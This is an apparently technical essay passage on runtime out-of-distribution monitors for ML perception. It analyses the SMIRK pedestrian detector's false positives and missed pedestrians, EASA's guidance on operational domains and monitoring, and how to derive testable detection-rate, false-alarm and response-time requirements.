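The recogniser needed help to meet the limit on false positives. The team had set its confidence threshold to reach 0.1% on the validation images, but on the internal test data, with new people and shapes, the rate within 80 m was 0.42%. The detector reduced it to 0.012%. These are the counts of images in both tests:

| Images with objects within 80 m | False positives | Missed pedestrians |
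|---|---|---|
| Internal test, recogniser alone | 444 | 173 |
| Internal test, with detector | 13 | 193 |
| Verification, recogniser alone | 330 | 210 |
| Verification, with detector | 23 | 2,972 |

In both tests the detector rejected every shape that the recogniser had mistaken for a person. The few remaining false positives were real pedestrians, so braking for them would have been right, but the recogniser had marked their positions too inaccurately for the detections to count as correct.

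On the internal test data, the detector caused only 20 additional misses. On the verification data, it removed 307 false positives but also 2,762 correct sightings, about nine for each false positive. The share of pedestrians missed rose from 0.14% to 2.0%.

The nine-to-one ratio depends on the mix of test images, about 97% of which showed pedestrians. Since the detector cancelled 1.8% of correct sightings, it would cancel more false sightings than correct ones wherever more than about 1.8% of the recogniser's sightings were false. That could easily happen on a road with many posts and few people. A simple count would still give a cancelled pedestrian and a cancelled cone equal weight.

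The losses were also uneven. The construction worker, the only adult man in the verification data, accounted for 2,546 of the 2,762 cancelled sightings. The detector rejected him in 3.8% of the images in which the recogniser had found him, compared with 0.3% for the child and 0.02% for the businesswoman. The development data contained no construction worker, so the detector may have rejected him because his clothing differed from the clothing in that data. His absence from the development data cannot be the whole explanation, because the child was absent too. Road workers are plausible pedestrians on a country road, but the wording of SYS-ML-REQ2 allows the detector to reject them.

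All the cancelled sightings were within 50 m. A car travelling below 45 km/h gets within 4 seconds of a stationary pedestrian only inside that range, so the detector's output there can determine whether SMIRK brakes at all.

Borg and colleagues report that SMIRK met every requirement, but for one requirement this depends on which of two limits applies. The specification allows SMIRK to miss a pedestrian more than once in at most 1% of sequences of five consecutive images, while the results use a limit of 3%. On the verification data, the recogniser alone missed more than once in 0.13% of sequences, which meets both limits. With the detector, the figure was 2.3%, which meets only the 3% limit.

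Simulator tests of the complete system did not expose the problem. In 25 scenarios with pedestrians, SMIRK braked at the first possible moment every time and avoided 23 collisions. In the other two scenarios, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 m ahead. In 13 further scenarios, SMIRK never braked for a shape. But only four of the 25 pedestrian scenarios involved the construction worker, and at a rejection rate of 3.8%, four attempts would usually not expose the problem.

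### The wording of SYS-ML-REQ2

The component "shall reject false positive input that does not resemble the training data". An input must therefore meet two conditions before the requirement applies to it, and the detector can check only one of them. It can estimate whether an image is unfamiliar, but if it could also tell that no pedestrian was there, SMIRK would not need the recogniser. The four possible cases, once the recogniser has reported a pedestrian, are:

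| | Resembles the training data | Does not resemble the training data |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian is there | SMIRK should brake, and the detector allows it | SMIRK should brake, but the detector prevents it |
| No pedestrian is there | SMIRK should not brake, but the detector allows it | SMIRK should not brake, and the detector prevents it |

SYS-ML-REQ2 covers only the bottom right case. The construction worker belongs in the top right, where a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would do the most harm. The bottom left contains false positives that look familiar, and the system requirement forbids these as strictly as any other ghost braking. The cylinder may belong there, because the team included it in the training data as an example of a non-pedestrian. Read literally, SYS-ML-REQ2 might not require SMIRK to reject cylinders, even though the team used them to set the threshold.

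The term "false positive" is also confusing. It describes an output, so an input cannot be a false positive. Borg and colleagues found that newcomers struggled to see how a detected pedestrian could count as a false positive, which happens when the recogniser marks the pedestrian's position badly. They eventually used "false positive" only for the recogniser's errors and "ghost braking" for the car's. SYS-ML-REQ2 uses "false positive", although it is about ghost braking.

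SYS-ML-REQ2 also sets no numerical limit, so under a strict reading a single accepted cone would violate it. The limit of 0.1% false positives per image partly compensates, but it applies to the recogniser and detector together, so a system with a better recogniser could meet it even if the detector were useless. The safety argument supports SYS-ML-REQ1 with measured performance and robustness, but it supports SYS-ML-REQ2 with the detector's architecture, which shows that a detector exists but is weak evidence that it rejects what it should.

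No separate limit applies to pedestrians that the detector rejects. They count only towards the general limit of 7% missed within 50 m. The recogniser alone missed 0.18%, so the detector could cancel sightings in almost 7% of images without breaking the limit. It raised the figure to 3.2%. A separate limit for the detector, derived from the missed-pedestrian hazard, would have revealed the problem with the construction worker much earlier.

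This matters because SMIRK does not brake when it rejects a detection. The team reasoned that the driver stays in control, and the hazard rating of a missed pedestrian relies on the same assumption. But an automatic emergency brake is most useful when the driver has failed to brake. SMIRK runs in the background without a user interface, so the driver would not learn that it had detected a possible pedestrian and rejected the detection.

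A warning or gentle braking after a rejection would make false alarms less dangerous, but would also bring back some of the nuisance of ghost braking. If SMIRK's team had chosen the response first, as Hodge and colleagues advise, it would have considered what happens to a real pedestrian after a rejection before deciding what to reject.

### What engineers find hard

SMIRK's developers wrote the scenarios, generated the data and could inspect every part of the system, but engineers in industry rarely have that much control. Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023), in *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, interviewed ten people who work on critical ML applications, mostly in the car and telecommunications industries. Five of them had trouble defining metrics for a runtime monitor. One engineer wanted to know which score would ensure a correct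 classification. A safety manager agreed that confidence was important but asked what could go wrong. A hazard analysis should answer that question before anyone chooses a score.

Four of the interviewees could treat the model only as a black box, so they could not trace how an error inside it would lead to a failure of the system. In one case, this was because the supplier did not want to reveal the details. *Automotive Perception Software Development* (2023), another interview study from the Swedish car industry, points out that carmakers depend heavily on suppliers for their software, so such cases are unlikely to be rare. A carmaker that buys a recogniser without seeing its training data cannot check a requirement like SYS-ML-REQ2, because it does not know what data the inputs must resemble.

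Six interviewees described missing requirements on the variety or completeness of data. One team had agreed to collect images in varying weather, but its engineer asked, "What does that mean?" Another wanted to know how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow. Better discipline would help, but part of the difficulty is inherent in ML. Dario and colleagues observe that developers usually turn to ML because they cannot fully specify the domain. They would still have to specify part of it to write a requirement that names its boundary.

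One engineer had also found, as in SMIRK, that passing the model's output through a second check lowered the rate of correct detections, which he considered good for safety but bad for performance. In an emergency braking system, safety and performance are harder to separate, because each lost detection may be a person. Another interviewee objected that monitors shift responsibility for safety away from the model, when the model and monitor should share it. Heyn and colleagues therefore recommend dividing the safety requirements between the two. SMIRK's two ML requirements are close to this division, but its results suggest that engineers must still test the two parts together, since every false alarm from the detector worsens performance on the recogniser's task.

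More recent interviews concern what happens after a team has agreed on its requirements. For *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 16 experts from car companies and research institutes between March and June 2025. They conclude that models, sensors and standards often change faster than the documents and tests that describe them, so the written requirement may stop matching what the system does. They call this semantic drift. The interviews covered perception systems in general, so they provide no direct evidence about detectors.

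SYS-ML-REQ2 would be especially prone to this problem because its meaning depends on "the training data". If the team retrained SMIRK with pictures of construction workers, the boundary of the domain would change without any change to the requirement's wording. The threshold of 0.004 and the old test results might no longer apply. A new camera could have the same effect, even if the model stayed the same. Saeeda and Abraham suggest that companies keep a register of the checks they have postponed, so that an outdated requirement at least remains visible.

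Someone must also decide which losses are acceptable. One engineer in their study said that a new version may perform worse in one respect if it improves something more important. For SMIRK, that would mean deciding how many missed construction workers to accept in exchange for less ghost braking. Industrial partners may not want to be associated with such a decision. Borg and colleagues report that theirs were very reluctant to appear anywhere that might suggest liability, even for a system that runs only in a simulator. The project went ahead after the team largely removed the record of which partner contributed what.

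## What standards and regulators ask for

SMIRK's team had to work out for itself that its pedestrian recogniser needed a check on unfamiliar inputs, but the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) explicitly asks for one when a company wants to use machine learning in a European aircraft. In Issue 02 of its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, published in March 2024, EASA asks developers to write requirements for detecting inputs outside the stated domain, build the monitors, and prepare pilots and other users for the alarms. EASA leaves the developer to decide how reliable the monitors must be.

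### Who has to follow the guidance

EASA writes each demand as a numbered objective for "the applicant", the company seeking approval. Many objectives include "anticipated means of compliance", which describe the evidence or design features EASA expects to accept. EASA calls the whole set neither definitive nor detailed, so the paper is not binding by itself. It can still affect a project, because EASA may refer to it in the documents it draws up for a particular certification. EASA also offers the paper to help applicants prepare for approval until formal rules exist.

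EASA's guidance covers aircraft, air traffic control, maintenance, training and aerodromes. At Level 1, the system supports a person, who makes every decision. At Level 2, it can also decide and act, but a person oversees and can override it. The model must be frozen when EASA approves it, so the guidance does not cover systems that keep learning in service.

Aviation engineers give each piece of software an assurance level based on how serious its failure would be. EASA will not initially accept any ML part that contains items at the two highest levels for airborne systems, A and B. It also rules out lowering the level of any item inside the ML part, so a developer could not add a monitor there and argue that the model now needs less rigorous development.

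EASA acknowledges that some of its objectives may require more than current technology can do. Monitoring image inputs is probably one example. EASA expects a boundary check to be fairly simple for a short table of sensor values and much harder for video.

### Two domains instead of one

Most authors use "operational design domain" (ODD) both for a whole system and for its ML component. EASA calls the conditions for the whole system its operational domain (OD) and applies the term ODD only to the "AI/ML constituent", which contains the model and may also contain conventional software.

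Suppose a camera system helps a pilot find the runway. Its OD might be daylight, no more than light rain and at least 5 km of visibility. The ODD restates these conditions in the detail that the model's developers need, and adds properties of the image itself. EASA mentions brightness, contrast and blur from camera vibration. Under Objective DA-03, the applicant should define these parameters and trace them to the corresponding OD parameters where those exist.

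This kind of boundary avoids part of the Munich problem, since a monitor can measure the brightness of an image but cannot detect a city limit. Other conditions remain hard to measure. EASA accepts that developers will have to define some of them, such as the weather or the time of year, by meaning, and wants experts to review the result. Even after the experts confirm that "light rain" belongs in the ODD, the aircraft still needs some way to recognise it.

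The ranges in the ODD can be narrower than those in the OD, because developers may restrict the model to conditions in which it performs well enough. In exceptional cases, EASA also allows a wider range if that improves the model. For example, the runway team might include moderate rain to make the model more dependable in light rain. If the aircraft then flies into moderate rain, it has left its OD, but the image is still inside the ODD, so a monitor of the ODD does not raise an alert. A team that widens a range this way needs a separate check on the OD.

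### What the developer should write down

EASA's Objective DA-02 lists the minimum requirements that an applicant should capture for the ML part. The operational requirements include monitoring of the ODD and of performance, "detection of OoD input data" and data recording.

EASA lists monitoring of the operational design domain (ODD) and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection separately, and an input can pass one check but fail the other. For example, if builders have covered half a runway with plastic sheeting, the light, rain and visibility may all be within their limits even though the image is unlike anything in the training data.

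DA-02 does not specify which distribution an OOD input lies outside. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a non-binding report by EASA and the Swiss avionics company Daedalean, uses the distribution that developers identify from the requirements. It describes inputs fitting this distribution as an essential prerequisite for any performance guarantee. Under this definition, the boundary depends on what the dataset should contain. If the requirements include runways dusted with snow but the team never photographed one, a snowy runway is still in-distribution. A detector trained on the photographs would probably flag it anyway, and whether a tester counts that as a false alarm or a correct detection depends on which distribution the requirement refers to.

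EASA expects developers to close gaps in training data before approval. It treats a lack of data from part of a model's ODD as "epistemic uncertainty", which more data can reduce, and handles it through the objectives on data and training. Under Objective DA-04, for instance, developers set requirements for how complete and representative the datasets must be. But data preparation can also create gaps. EASA allows developers to remove outliers from a dataset in some cases, and if they discard an unusual but genuine runway image, the model is not trained on that kind of input.

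The guidance also calls for the model itself to be robust, which EASA defines as maintaining performance in all foreseeable conditions, including adverse ones such as OOD cases. An applicant should therefore make the model handle some OOD inputs and also provide a way to detect them. These aims can conflict, because the more OOD inputs the model handles well, the more correct answers the detector will reject.

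Objectives DA-08 and DA-09 cover what EASA calls "derived" requirements, which come out of the work on data, training or implementation and may not trace back to a higher-level requirement. The applicant should pass them to the safety assessment and determine how they affect it. SMIRK's rule that a rejected object stays rejected for the rest of the encounter could be a derived requirement, and a safety assessor who received it would have had reason to question it.

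### What the system should monitor

Under objective EXP-05, the finished system should be able to monitor whether its inputs stay within the ODD, "both in terms of input parameter range and distribution". The system can check the range from a single reading, for example by comparing an image's brightness with two limits. The distribution can shift while every reading stays in range, and this can raise the overall error rate, as Pai's definition of failure probability implies. A monitor can detect such a shift only by recording inputs over time and comparing their frequencies with those the developers assumed.

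Two other objectives concern outputs. The aim of EXP-06 is to monitor whether outputs stay within specified performance limits. In flight, the system has no correct answer to compare its output with, and EASA gives no means of compliance for this objective. EXP-07 is more practical because the system computes its confidence in an output and checks it against a specified level. This check is useful only if confidence falls when the model is wrong, and it did not fall for the decorative blue board in India.

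| EASA text | What the applicant should provide | Boundary | Type of demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-01, third means of compliance | monitoring, and functions that keep operation safe outside the domain | OD and ODD | detection and response |
| DA-02 | written requirements for ODD monitoring, OOD detection and recording | ODD and a distribution | requirement for detection |
| EXP-05 | a check on the range and distribution of inputs | ODD | detection |
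| EXP-06 and EXP-07 | checks on performance and confidence | close to the model scope | detection |
| EXP-18 | training and procedures for handling monitor outputs | ODD and confidence | response |
| EXP-19 | timely information about unsafe operating conditions | conditions in which the system is unsafe | response |

None of the objectives in the table uses the training data as the boundary. A developer who wants a check against the dataset itself can include it under DA-02, but has to state this requirement explicitly.

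EASA also wants the system to record its monitors' outputs. The maker can use the recordings to look for drift, a gradual departure of the inputs from those assumed in the ODD, and investigators can use them after an accident. In NHTSA's investigation of Tesla, for example, time-stamped monitor outputs would help show what the cars had recognised and when.

### What should happen after an alarm

EASA says the ML part should have functions that maintain the intended behaviour when an input is outside the ODD but the aircraft is still inside its OD. For example, when vibration blurs the camera image, the runway system might estimate the runway's position for a few seconds from the last clear images and the aircraft's measured motion. Outside the OD, EASA holds that the system cannot fulfil its intended function, so safety then depends on monitoring, alerts and procedures. In dense fog, the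 runway system might withdraw its guidance and alert the pilot to use another system.

EASA lists monitoring, continued function outside the ODD and safe operation outside the OD, and expects "these means or a combination of them" to be necessary. A developer could read this as allowing a fallback without a monitor. That would work for a safeguard that is always active, such as a limit on how fast the reported runway position may move, but a fallback that replaces the model needs something to trigger it. In any case, EASA asks for an input monitor in EXP-05.

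At Levels 1 and 2, much of the response depends on the user. EASA asks for training and instructions on what to do when the monitor reports a problem (EXP-18), and for information that lets the user correct the situation "in a timely manner" (EXP-19). It does not specify a time limit in seconds, and a suitable one would vary widely between a pilot just above the runway and a technician reading an inspection image. EXP-19 would still rule out an alert that comes immediately before impact, as happened in some crashes NHTSA reviewed.

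In *EASA releases latest issue of its Concept Paper on Artificial Intelligence for comment*, EASA (2026) announced a Proposed Issue 03 that extends the guidance to Level 3, where the user may supervise remotely or be absent. An alert is no use if nobody supervises the aircraft, so the system would need an automatic response for every alarm. A missed detection or a false alarm would then lead to the wrong action, with no person to correct it.

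### From guidance to rules

EASA published proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. It adds techniques that Issue 02 left out, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. EASA describes it as the last concept paper planned under its current AI programme.

EASA is developing binding rules separately. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which contains draft specifications on the trustworthiness of AI in aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that the notice was the first of two stages in the proposal and that the public had three months to comment. In September 2026 EASA still described the document as a proposal, so its specifications did not yet bind applicants.

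The draft responds to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, a law for all sectors that entered into force in August 2024 and whose duties apply in phases. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, EASA wants to give the industry technical guidance in line with the Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems. Article 108 of the Act amends the basic EU law on aviation safety. EASA intends to apply the new specifications first to the aviation fields identified in that article, and hopes to extend the framework to other fields later.

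Regulators outside Europe may use the same ideas without adopting the same rules. In *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) suggested questions for authorities to put to applicants. Several of them concern the domain:

- What are the boundaries of the system's intended operational domain, and what should nobody use it for?
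- Does the evidence cover abnormal and edge-case conditions as well as normal ones?
- How will the organisation detect and manage data drift after deployment?
- Is the role that the design gives to the human realistic in abnormal operation?

EASA advises authorities to obtain the operational limits and the post-deployment monitoring plan before discussing detailed routes to approval. Hodge and colleagues similarly advise starting early.

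### Where the numbers come from

Hodge and colleagues want every specification to state a detection rate and a false alarm rate. EASA's table of monitoring objectives contains neither. EASA asks the applicant to choose the performance metrics and link them to the safety assessment, in which more severe failures must be less probable. The overall aim is for a system with ML to pose no more risk than an equivalent system without it.

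A developer can derive a detection rate from such an assessment. Let q be the share of approaches on which the runway system receives inputs from outside its ODD, and T the largest share on which it may give dangerously wrong guidance for that reason. If the model fails on every such input, as Kläs and colleagues would assume, the detection rate d must satisfy

q(1 − d) ≤ T, and therefore d ≥ 1 − T/q.

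Suppose the system is outside its ODD on one approach in 200 and is allowed to mislead the pilot on at most one in 100,000. The detector must then catch at least 99.8% of the approaches outside the ODD. If the developers narrow the ODD so that the system is outside it on one approach in 50, the detector must catch at least 99.95%. A narrower ODD makes the model easier to approve but requires a more sensitive detector. It also leads to more alarms, and EXP-05 sets no limit on how many of them may be false.

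Developers also get little help in moving from the system's operating conditions to the details of the model. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) criticises EASA's framework on this point, and identifies defining and linking the OD, the ODD and the neural networks as a key remaining difficulty. The value of q in the example depends on these definitions, so two competent teams could derive different detection rates for the same aircraft.

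Industry standards may fill some of the gaps. When Issue 02 appeared, EASA expected to complete its means of compliance partly with a standard being prepared by a joint working group of EUROCAE and SAE, two bodies that write technical standards for aviation. Outside aviation, the German standards institute DIN published the specification *Goals, Methods and Metrics for Automated/Semi-Automated Runtime Monitoring of AI Systems* in December 2025. It deals with losses of performance that no attacker has caused, including those caused by ordinary changes in weather or equipment. Shared metrics would make detectors easier to compare, but the tolerable risk T would still differ between uses.

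The applicant must also justify the number. Where a safety assessment needs probabilities, EASA asks for conservative estimates of how often the ML part will fail. Kläs and colleagues count no risk reduction from learned detectors in their calculation. If the runway team did the same, d would be zero, and the system would exceed its limit by a factor of 500. The team would then have to keep the aircraft out of the excluded conditions with a method it can show to be reliable, such as a weather limit in the flight manual or a conventional sensor that measures visibility.

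## Writing the requirement so that it can be tested

EASA tells applicants to write a requirement for detecting OOD inputs but does not supply the wording or the figures. If the requirement were only "The system shall detect OOD inputs," one team could test a detector with dense fog and another with unfamiliar signs, and they could reach opposite verdicts without either making a mistake. To prevent this, the requirement has to specify the domain, the departures from it that must be detected, the unit of counting, the detection rate, the false alarm rate, the permitted delay, the system's response, and the confidence the developer must have in the figures.

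### What the short version leaves open

*Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* gives the example of a runway image that closely resembles the training images except for an eagle in the top left corner. A check against the training data might reject this image, but a check against the ODD would accept it if the ODD does not mention birds, so the requirement has to specify which domain to check against. Defining OOD inputs as those that "differ significantly from the training data" doesn't help because, as Cheng and colleagues point out, that definition is ambiguous.

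Even after the domain is named, testers need to know which departures from it to try. Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, warn that the conditions people find difficult, such as fog or rain, may not be the ones in which a model fails. They show a network that labelled street art on a building as a bus. They propose probing the trained model to find where it fails, though they are unsure how feasible this is. A list of departures should at least draw on the model's known failures as well as the domain description.

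The list also needs to state how far outside the domain each condition must be before the system has to detect it. If the domain ends at a visibility of 200 m, no detector can reliably distinguish 199 m from 201 m, and the model will perform about equally well at both. A practical requirement leaves a gap, for example by calling for detection only below 150 m and ignoring test results between 150 m and 200 m.

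An error rate is hard to interpret unless the requirement states its unit. Kläs and colleagues note that IEC 61508, a general safety standard, uses a failure rate for functions that run continuously, such as collision avoidance, and a failure probability for functions that run on demand, such as a manual shutdown. A sign recogniser runs continuously, so its developers could count errors per image, per ten-second segment or per journey. Suppose the camera takes ten images a second, the detector wrongly flags 0.028% of them, and one flagged image is enough to raise an alarm. If mistakes on successive images were independent, 2.8% of ten-second segments would contain a false alarm, nearly 100 times the rate per image. Successive images look alike, so the real figure would be lower, but the rate per image alone isn't enough to calculate it.

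*Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026), a paper on monitoring robots, uses the longest unit, a whole run. It defines the false alarm rate as the share of successful runs in which the monitor raises any alarm. By this measure, the same detector has a higher rate on longer runs. If it wrongly flags one segment in 3,600, it will disturb about 10% of one-hour journeys and 39% of five-hour ones.

The unit also affects what can be detected. In 2018 an automated test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. As Ryan and McDermid recount, the system repeatedly changed its classification of the pedestrian and lost track of the path. A check of single images could have missed this pattern, but a check over several seconds could have revealed it. Ryan and McDermid also ask whether a system can tolerate brief departures from its domain, or even fairly frequent ones. The requirement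 can settle this by setting a minimum duration for a departure to count, such as two seconds.

The requirement should also state a confidence level, because a test only estimates the true failure rate. To claim with 99.99% confidence that their stop-sign component misses at most 0.2% of signs, Kläs and colleagues would accept fewer than 149 misses in 100,000 test images, although 0.2% of 100,000 is 200. Without a stated confidence level, the developer could pass with 200 misses, when the true rate could easily be above the limit. The confidence level also determines how much test data the developer needs.

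### Deriving the detection rate

Safety standards rarely supply the numbers a testable requirement needs. One engineer told Heyn and colleagues that ISO 26262 specifies how many hardware faults per hour are acceptable but gives no failure rates for software. Kläs and colleagues suggest starting with the acceptable risk for the whole function. One possible criterion is a positive risk balance, under which an automated function must do less harm overall than the human driving it replaces.

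Suppose that a conventional safety analysis has turned such a criterion into a budget for the European sign recogniser, installed in a car that drives itself. All the inputs in this example are assumed and describe no real car:

| Assumed input | Value |
|---|---|
| Unit of decision | ten-second segment |
| Share of segments outside the domain, q | 2% |
| Model's error rate outside the domain, e_out | 30% |
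| Model's error rate inside the domain, e_in | 0.05% |
| Budget for unflagged errors | 0.1% of all segments |
| Tolerable false alarms | one per ten hours inside the domain |

The budget limits the residual hazard, which is the share of all segments in which the model is wrong and the detector raises no alarm. For a detection rate d, it is

R = q · e_out · (1 − d) + (1 − q) · e_in.

Without a detector, d is zero and R is 0.6% + 0.049% = 0.649%, more than six times the budget. The 0.049% comes from errors inside the domain, which a domain check will not catch except by accident. That leaves 0.051% for errors outside it, so

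d ≥ 1 − 0.051/0.6 = 91.5%.

The budget allows one unflagged error in 1,000 segments, or about one every 2.8 hours. That rate is acceptable only if other parts of the car stop most errors from becoming dangerous, for instance by comparing the recogniser's reading with the speed limit on a map.

The formula assumes that, outside the domain, the detector is as likely to flag a segment in which the model is wrong as one in which it is right. In other words, detection is independent of error there. This can easily be false. Suppose the 2% consists of two kinds of departure:

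- Dense fog makes up 1.5% of all segments, and the model errs on 20% of these.
- Signs that are not on the recogniser's list make up 0.5%, and the model errs on 60% of these.

Each kind then produces errors in 0.3% of all segments. A detector that catches all the fog but only 66% of the unlisted signs meets the required overall detection rate of 91.5%. But it misses about a third of the errors on unlisted signs, and the residual hazard is 0.151%, about 1.5 times the budget.

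Setting a separate rate for each kind of departure removes this problem. The developer could also require the detector to flag 91.5% of the out-of-domain segments *that the model gets wrong*. This requires no assumption about independence, but it does require labelled recordings and a new test for each version of the model.

A more cautious developer would follow Kläs and colleagues and assume that the model fails in every segment outside the domain. This raises the required detection rate by six percentage points, to about 97.5%. The developer then needs neither the estimate of 30% nor the assumption that detection is independent of error, because the stricter target is sufficient even if every segment the detector misses contains an error.

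The share q will not stay at 2% either. In their stop-sign example, Kläs and colleagues let this share grow over time and would estimate it pessimistically from fleet data and expert opinion. If q rose to 3% in the example here, the detector would need to catch about 94.3% instead of 91.5%. The requirement should therefore include the date and source of the estimate, so that readers can tell when to revise it.

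### False alarms and base rates

Ten hours inside the domain contain 3,600 ten-second segments, so one false alarm in that time is a false alarm rate of 1/3,600, or about 0.028%.

This limit is far stricter than the false alarm rates at which researchers usually compare detectors. They often set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar inputs, so the detector raises a false alarm on the other 5%. The car makes 360 decisions an hour, so this would produce 18 false alarms an hour, 180 times the permitted number.

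Published figures can also mislead because "95%" can refer to either of two rates. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), which compares detectors for systems that learn by trial and error, sets the threshold to catch 95% of anomalies and puts no limit on the false alarm rate. For a detector that used time-series features, the false alarm rate averaged 38% over nine kinds of anomaly. A supplier who advertises "95%" should have to say which rate it is.

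The two rates also do not tell a driver how likely an alarm is to be right. That depends on the base rate, the share of segments that really are outside the domain. If α is the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

q · d / (q · d + (1 − q) · α).

If a detector with a detection rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 5% judges 10,000 segments, 200 of which lie outside the domain, it flags 190 of those 200 and 490 of the 9,800 inside the domain. Only 190 of its 680 alarms, about 28%, are correct. The share would fall to about 4% for the same detector in a region where 0.2% of segments lie outside the domain. At the rates derived above, 91.5% for detection and 0.028% for false alarms, more than 98% of alarms would be correct where q is 2%.

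Security researchers have known about this effect since at least 2000, when Stefan Axelsson argued that software for detecting intruders in a computer network needs a low false alarm rate as well as a high detection rate. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) revisited his paper and found that there was still no clear understanding of what "low" meant.

A detector's alarms can be right far less often in deployment than in testing if unusual cases are common in the test data but rare in deployment. In *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026), an average of 95.5% of a detector's alarms were right on two datasets consisting mostly or entirely of true cases. On a third dataset, in which 10.5% of cases were true, only 18.3% of its alarms were right, close to the 17.7% that the formula had predicted. The detector had a false alarm rate of 36%, which was hard to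 see on the first two datasets because they contained few or no cases that could cause a false alarm.

A requirement should therefore specify the detection rate and the false alarm rate, and leave the share of correct alarms to be calculated for each place of use. That calculation can change which detector looks better. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compared a single detector of AI-generated images with an ensemble of several detectors. If 1% of images were AI-generated, 57% of the single detector's alarms would be correct but only 13% of the ensemble's, because the ensemble's false alarm rate was 9.4 times as high.

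How many false alarms are tolerable depends on who has to deal with them. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) recommends setting the threshold by the number of alerts that an operations team can handle. For example, a remote operator looking after 50 self-driving cars would receive 900 false alarms an hour if each car raised 18 an hour, but five an hour if each car raised one every ten hours.

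The false alarm limit applies only inside the domain, but the detector also rejects correct outputs outside it. In the example, the recogniser is right in 70% of the segments outside its domain, and a detector with a 91.5% detection rate rejects most of these correct outputs. These rejections make up 1.28% of all segments, while false alarms inside the domain add only 0.03%. Nearly all rejections of correct outputs therefore result from the choice of boundary, and a stricter false alarm limit would hardly reduce them.

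### Time from onset to safe state

A detector can have an excellent detection rate and still raise its alarms too late. AUROC is a standard score for how well a detector separates unusual inputs from normal ones. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, notes that two detectors with similar AUROC can differ in safety value if one raises its alarm after the last moment for a safe intervention. The survey recommends reporting this deadline and any harm that occurs before the alarm. To measure the delay, testers also need a reliable record of when each departure from the training domain began.

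The deadline has to cover the whole chain:

t_detect + t_switch + t_respond ≤ t_deadline.

Suppose a car enters dense fog at 70 km/h. Its detector takes 2 seconds to flag the fog, the switch to the fallback takes 0.5 seconds, and braking gently to a halt at 3 m/s² takes 6.5 seconds. The car stops after 9 seconds and about 112 m. With a detector that needs 10 seconds, it would travel about 267 m. If an obstacle lies 150 m into the fog, the car avoids a collision only with the faster detector, even if both detectors flag every fog bank.

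Average delay is a poor basis for a clause on detection time. *Progress Probes $P^2$* defines detection time as the first moment at which the score exceeds the threshold, and averages it over the failed runs in which the monitor raised an alarm. This average excludes failed runs without an alarm, so a detector can appear faster by missing the slow, difficult cases. The average can also hide a few very late alarms among many early ones. A clause that counts any alarm after the deadline as a missed detection avoids both problems.

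Computing power limits how short the delay can be. An engineer interviewed by Heyn and colleagues said that a car has little computing power to spare, so the monitor must use very little memory and processing time, or perhaps run on a separate device. Developers should therefore measure the delay on the hardware the car will use.

### Choosing the response

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper on robots and other machines that act in the physical world, recommends specifying five things for each monitored condition: the assumption behind it, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who has the authority to confirm or resolve the event. The list doesn't include error rates, but it does include the response and the person responsible, which are often missing from requirements for detectors.

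For the sign recogniser, the main responses are these:

| Response | What the car does | What must hold outside the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Reject one output | ignores the new reading and keeps the last confirmed speed limit | the old limit still applies |
| Degraded operation | drives more slowly and takes speed limits from a map | the map is up to date and the other sensors work |
| Handover | asks a person to drive | the person is attentive and can see the road, and the car is safe until then |
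| Safe stop | stops in a place where other traffic is unlikely to hit it | such a place is within reach, and the car can get there without the recogniser |

The more disruptive the response, the stricter the false alarm limit must be. Unnecessarily ignoring a sign reading causes little trouble, but a car that stops once an hour for no reason is useless and may cause a collision. A developer who cannot reach a false alarm rate of 0.028% could therefore allow more false alarms for rejecting a reading and keep the strict limit for stopping the car.

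Good detection figures do not guarantee that the response to an alarm will help. *RESCUE* (2026) tested this for monitors of robots whose models turn images and instructions into movements. It checked 15 combinations of a monitor and a test set-up against five common criteria for detection and timing, and the monitors passed 61 of the 75 checks. Yet in all 15 combinations, acting on the alarms was no better than never intervening. In five of them the monitor did better than random alarms at the same rate, but so did a decoy signal that was deliberately wrong. These results come from robot tasks, and a car with a different fallback could do better, but they give developers good reason to test the detector and the response together.

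The law may rule out some responses. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles and has since been amended, includes vehicles that a person can also drive. Its 2022 text allows these vehicles to switch between automated and manual mode only when stationary. If such a vehicle meets fog while driving itself at 70 km/h, it must slow down and stop by itself before a person can take over.

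The same regulation calls the stop a minimal risk manoeuvre and the result a minimal risk condition, a "stable and stopped state of the vehicle that reduces the risk of a crash". It also lists slowing down and remote intervention among the possible responses when a vehicle reaches the boundary of its ODD. China's national standard for automated driving, GB 44721:2026, requires a similar manoeuvre in cars that rely on a person as a fallback. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows vehicle regulations, the car must perform it if that person fails to take over. The standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027.

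### A fallback that works outside the domain

An alarm means that the car is probably in conditions its developers did not prepare the recogniser for. The fallback has to work in those same conditions, which may impair it too. Fog can hide signs from the camera and the road from a driver. Snow that covers signs also makes the road slippery, and if it halves the braking force, the car in the earlier example needs 126 m to brake instead of 63 m.

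The budget shows how much this matters. Let r be the share of flagged segments outside the domain in which the fallback leads to a dangerous outcome. The total share of dangerous segments is then

q · e_out · (1 − d) + (1 − q) · e_in + q · d · r.

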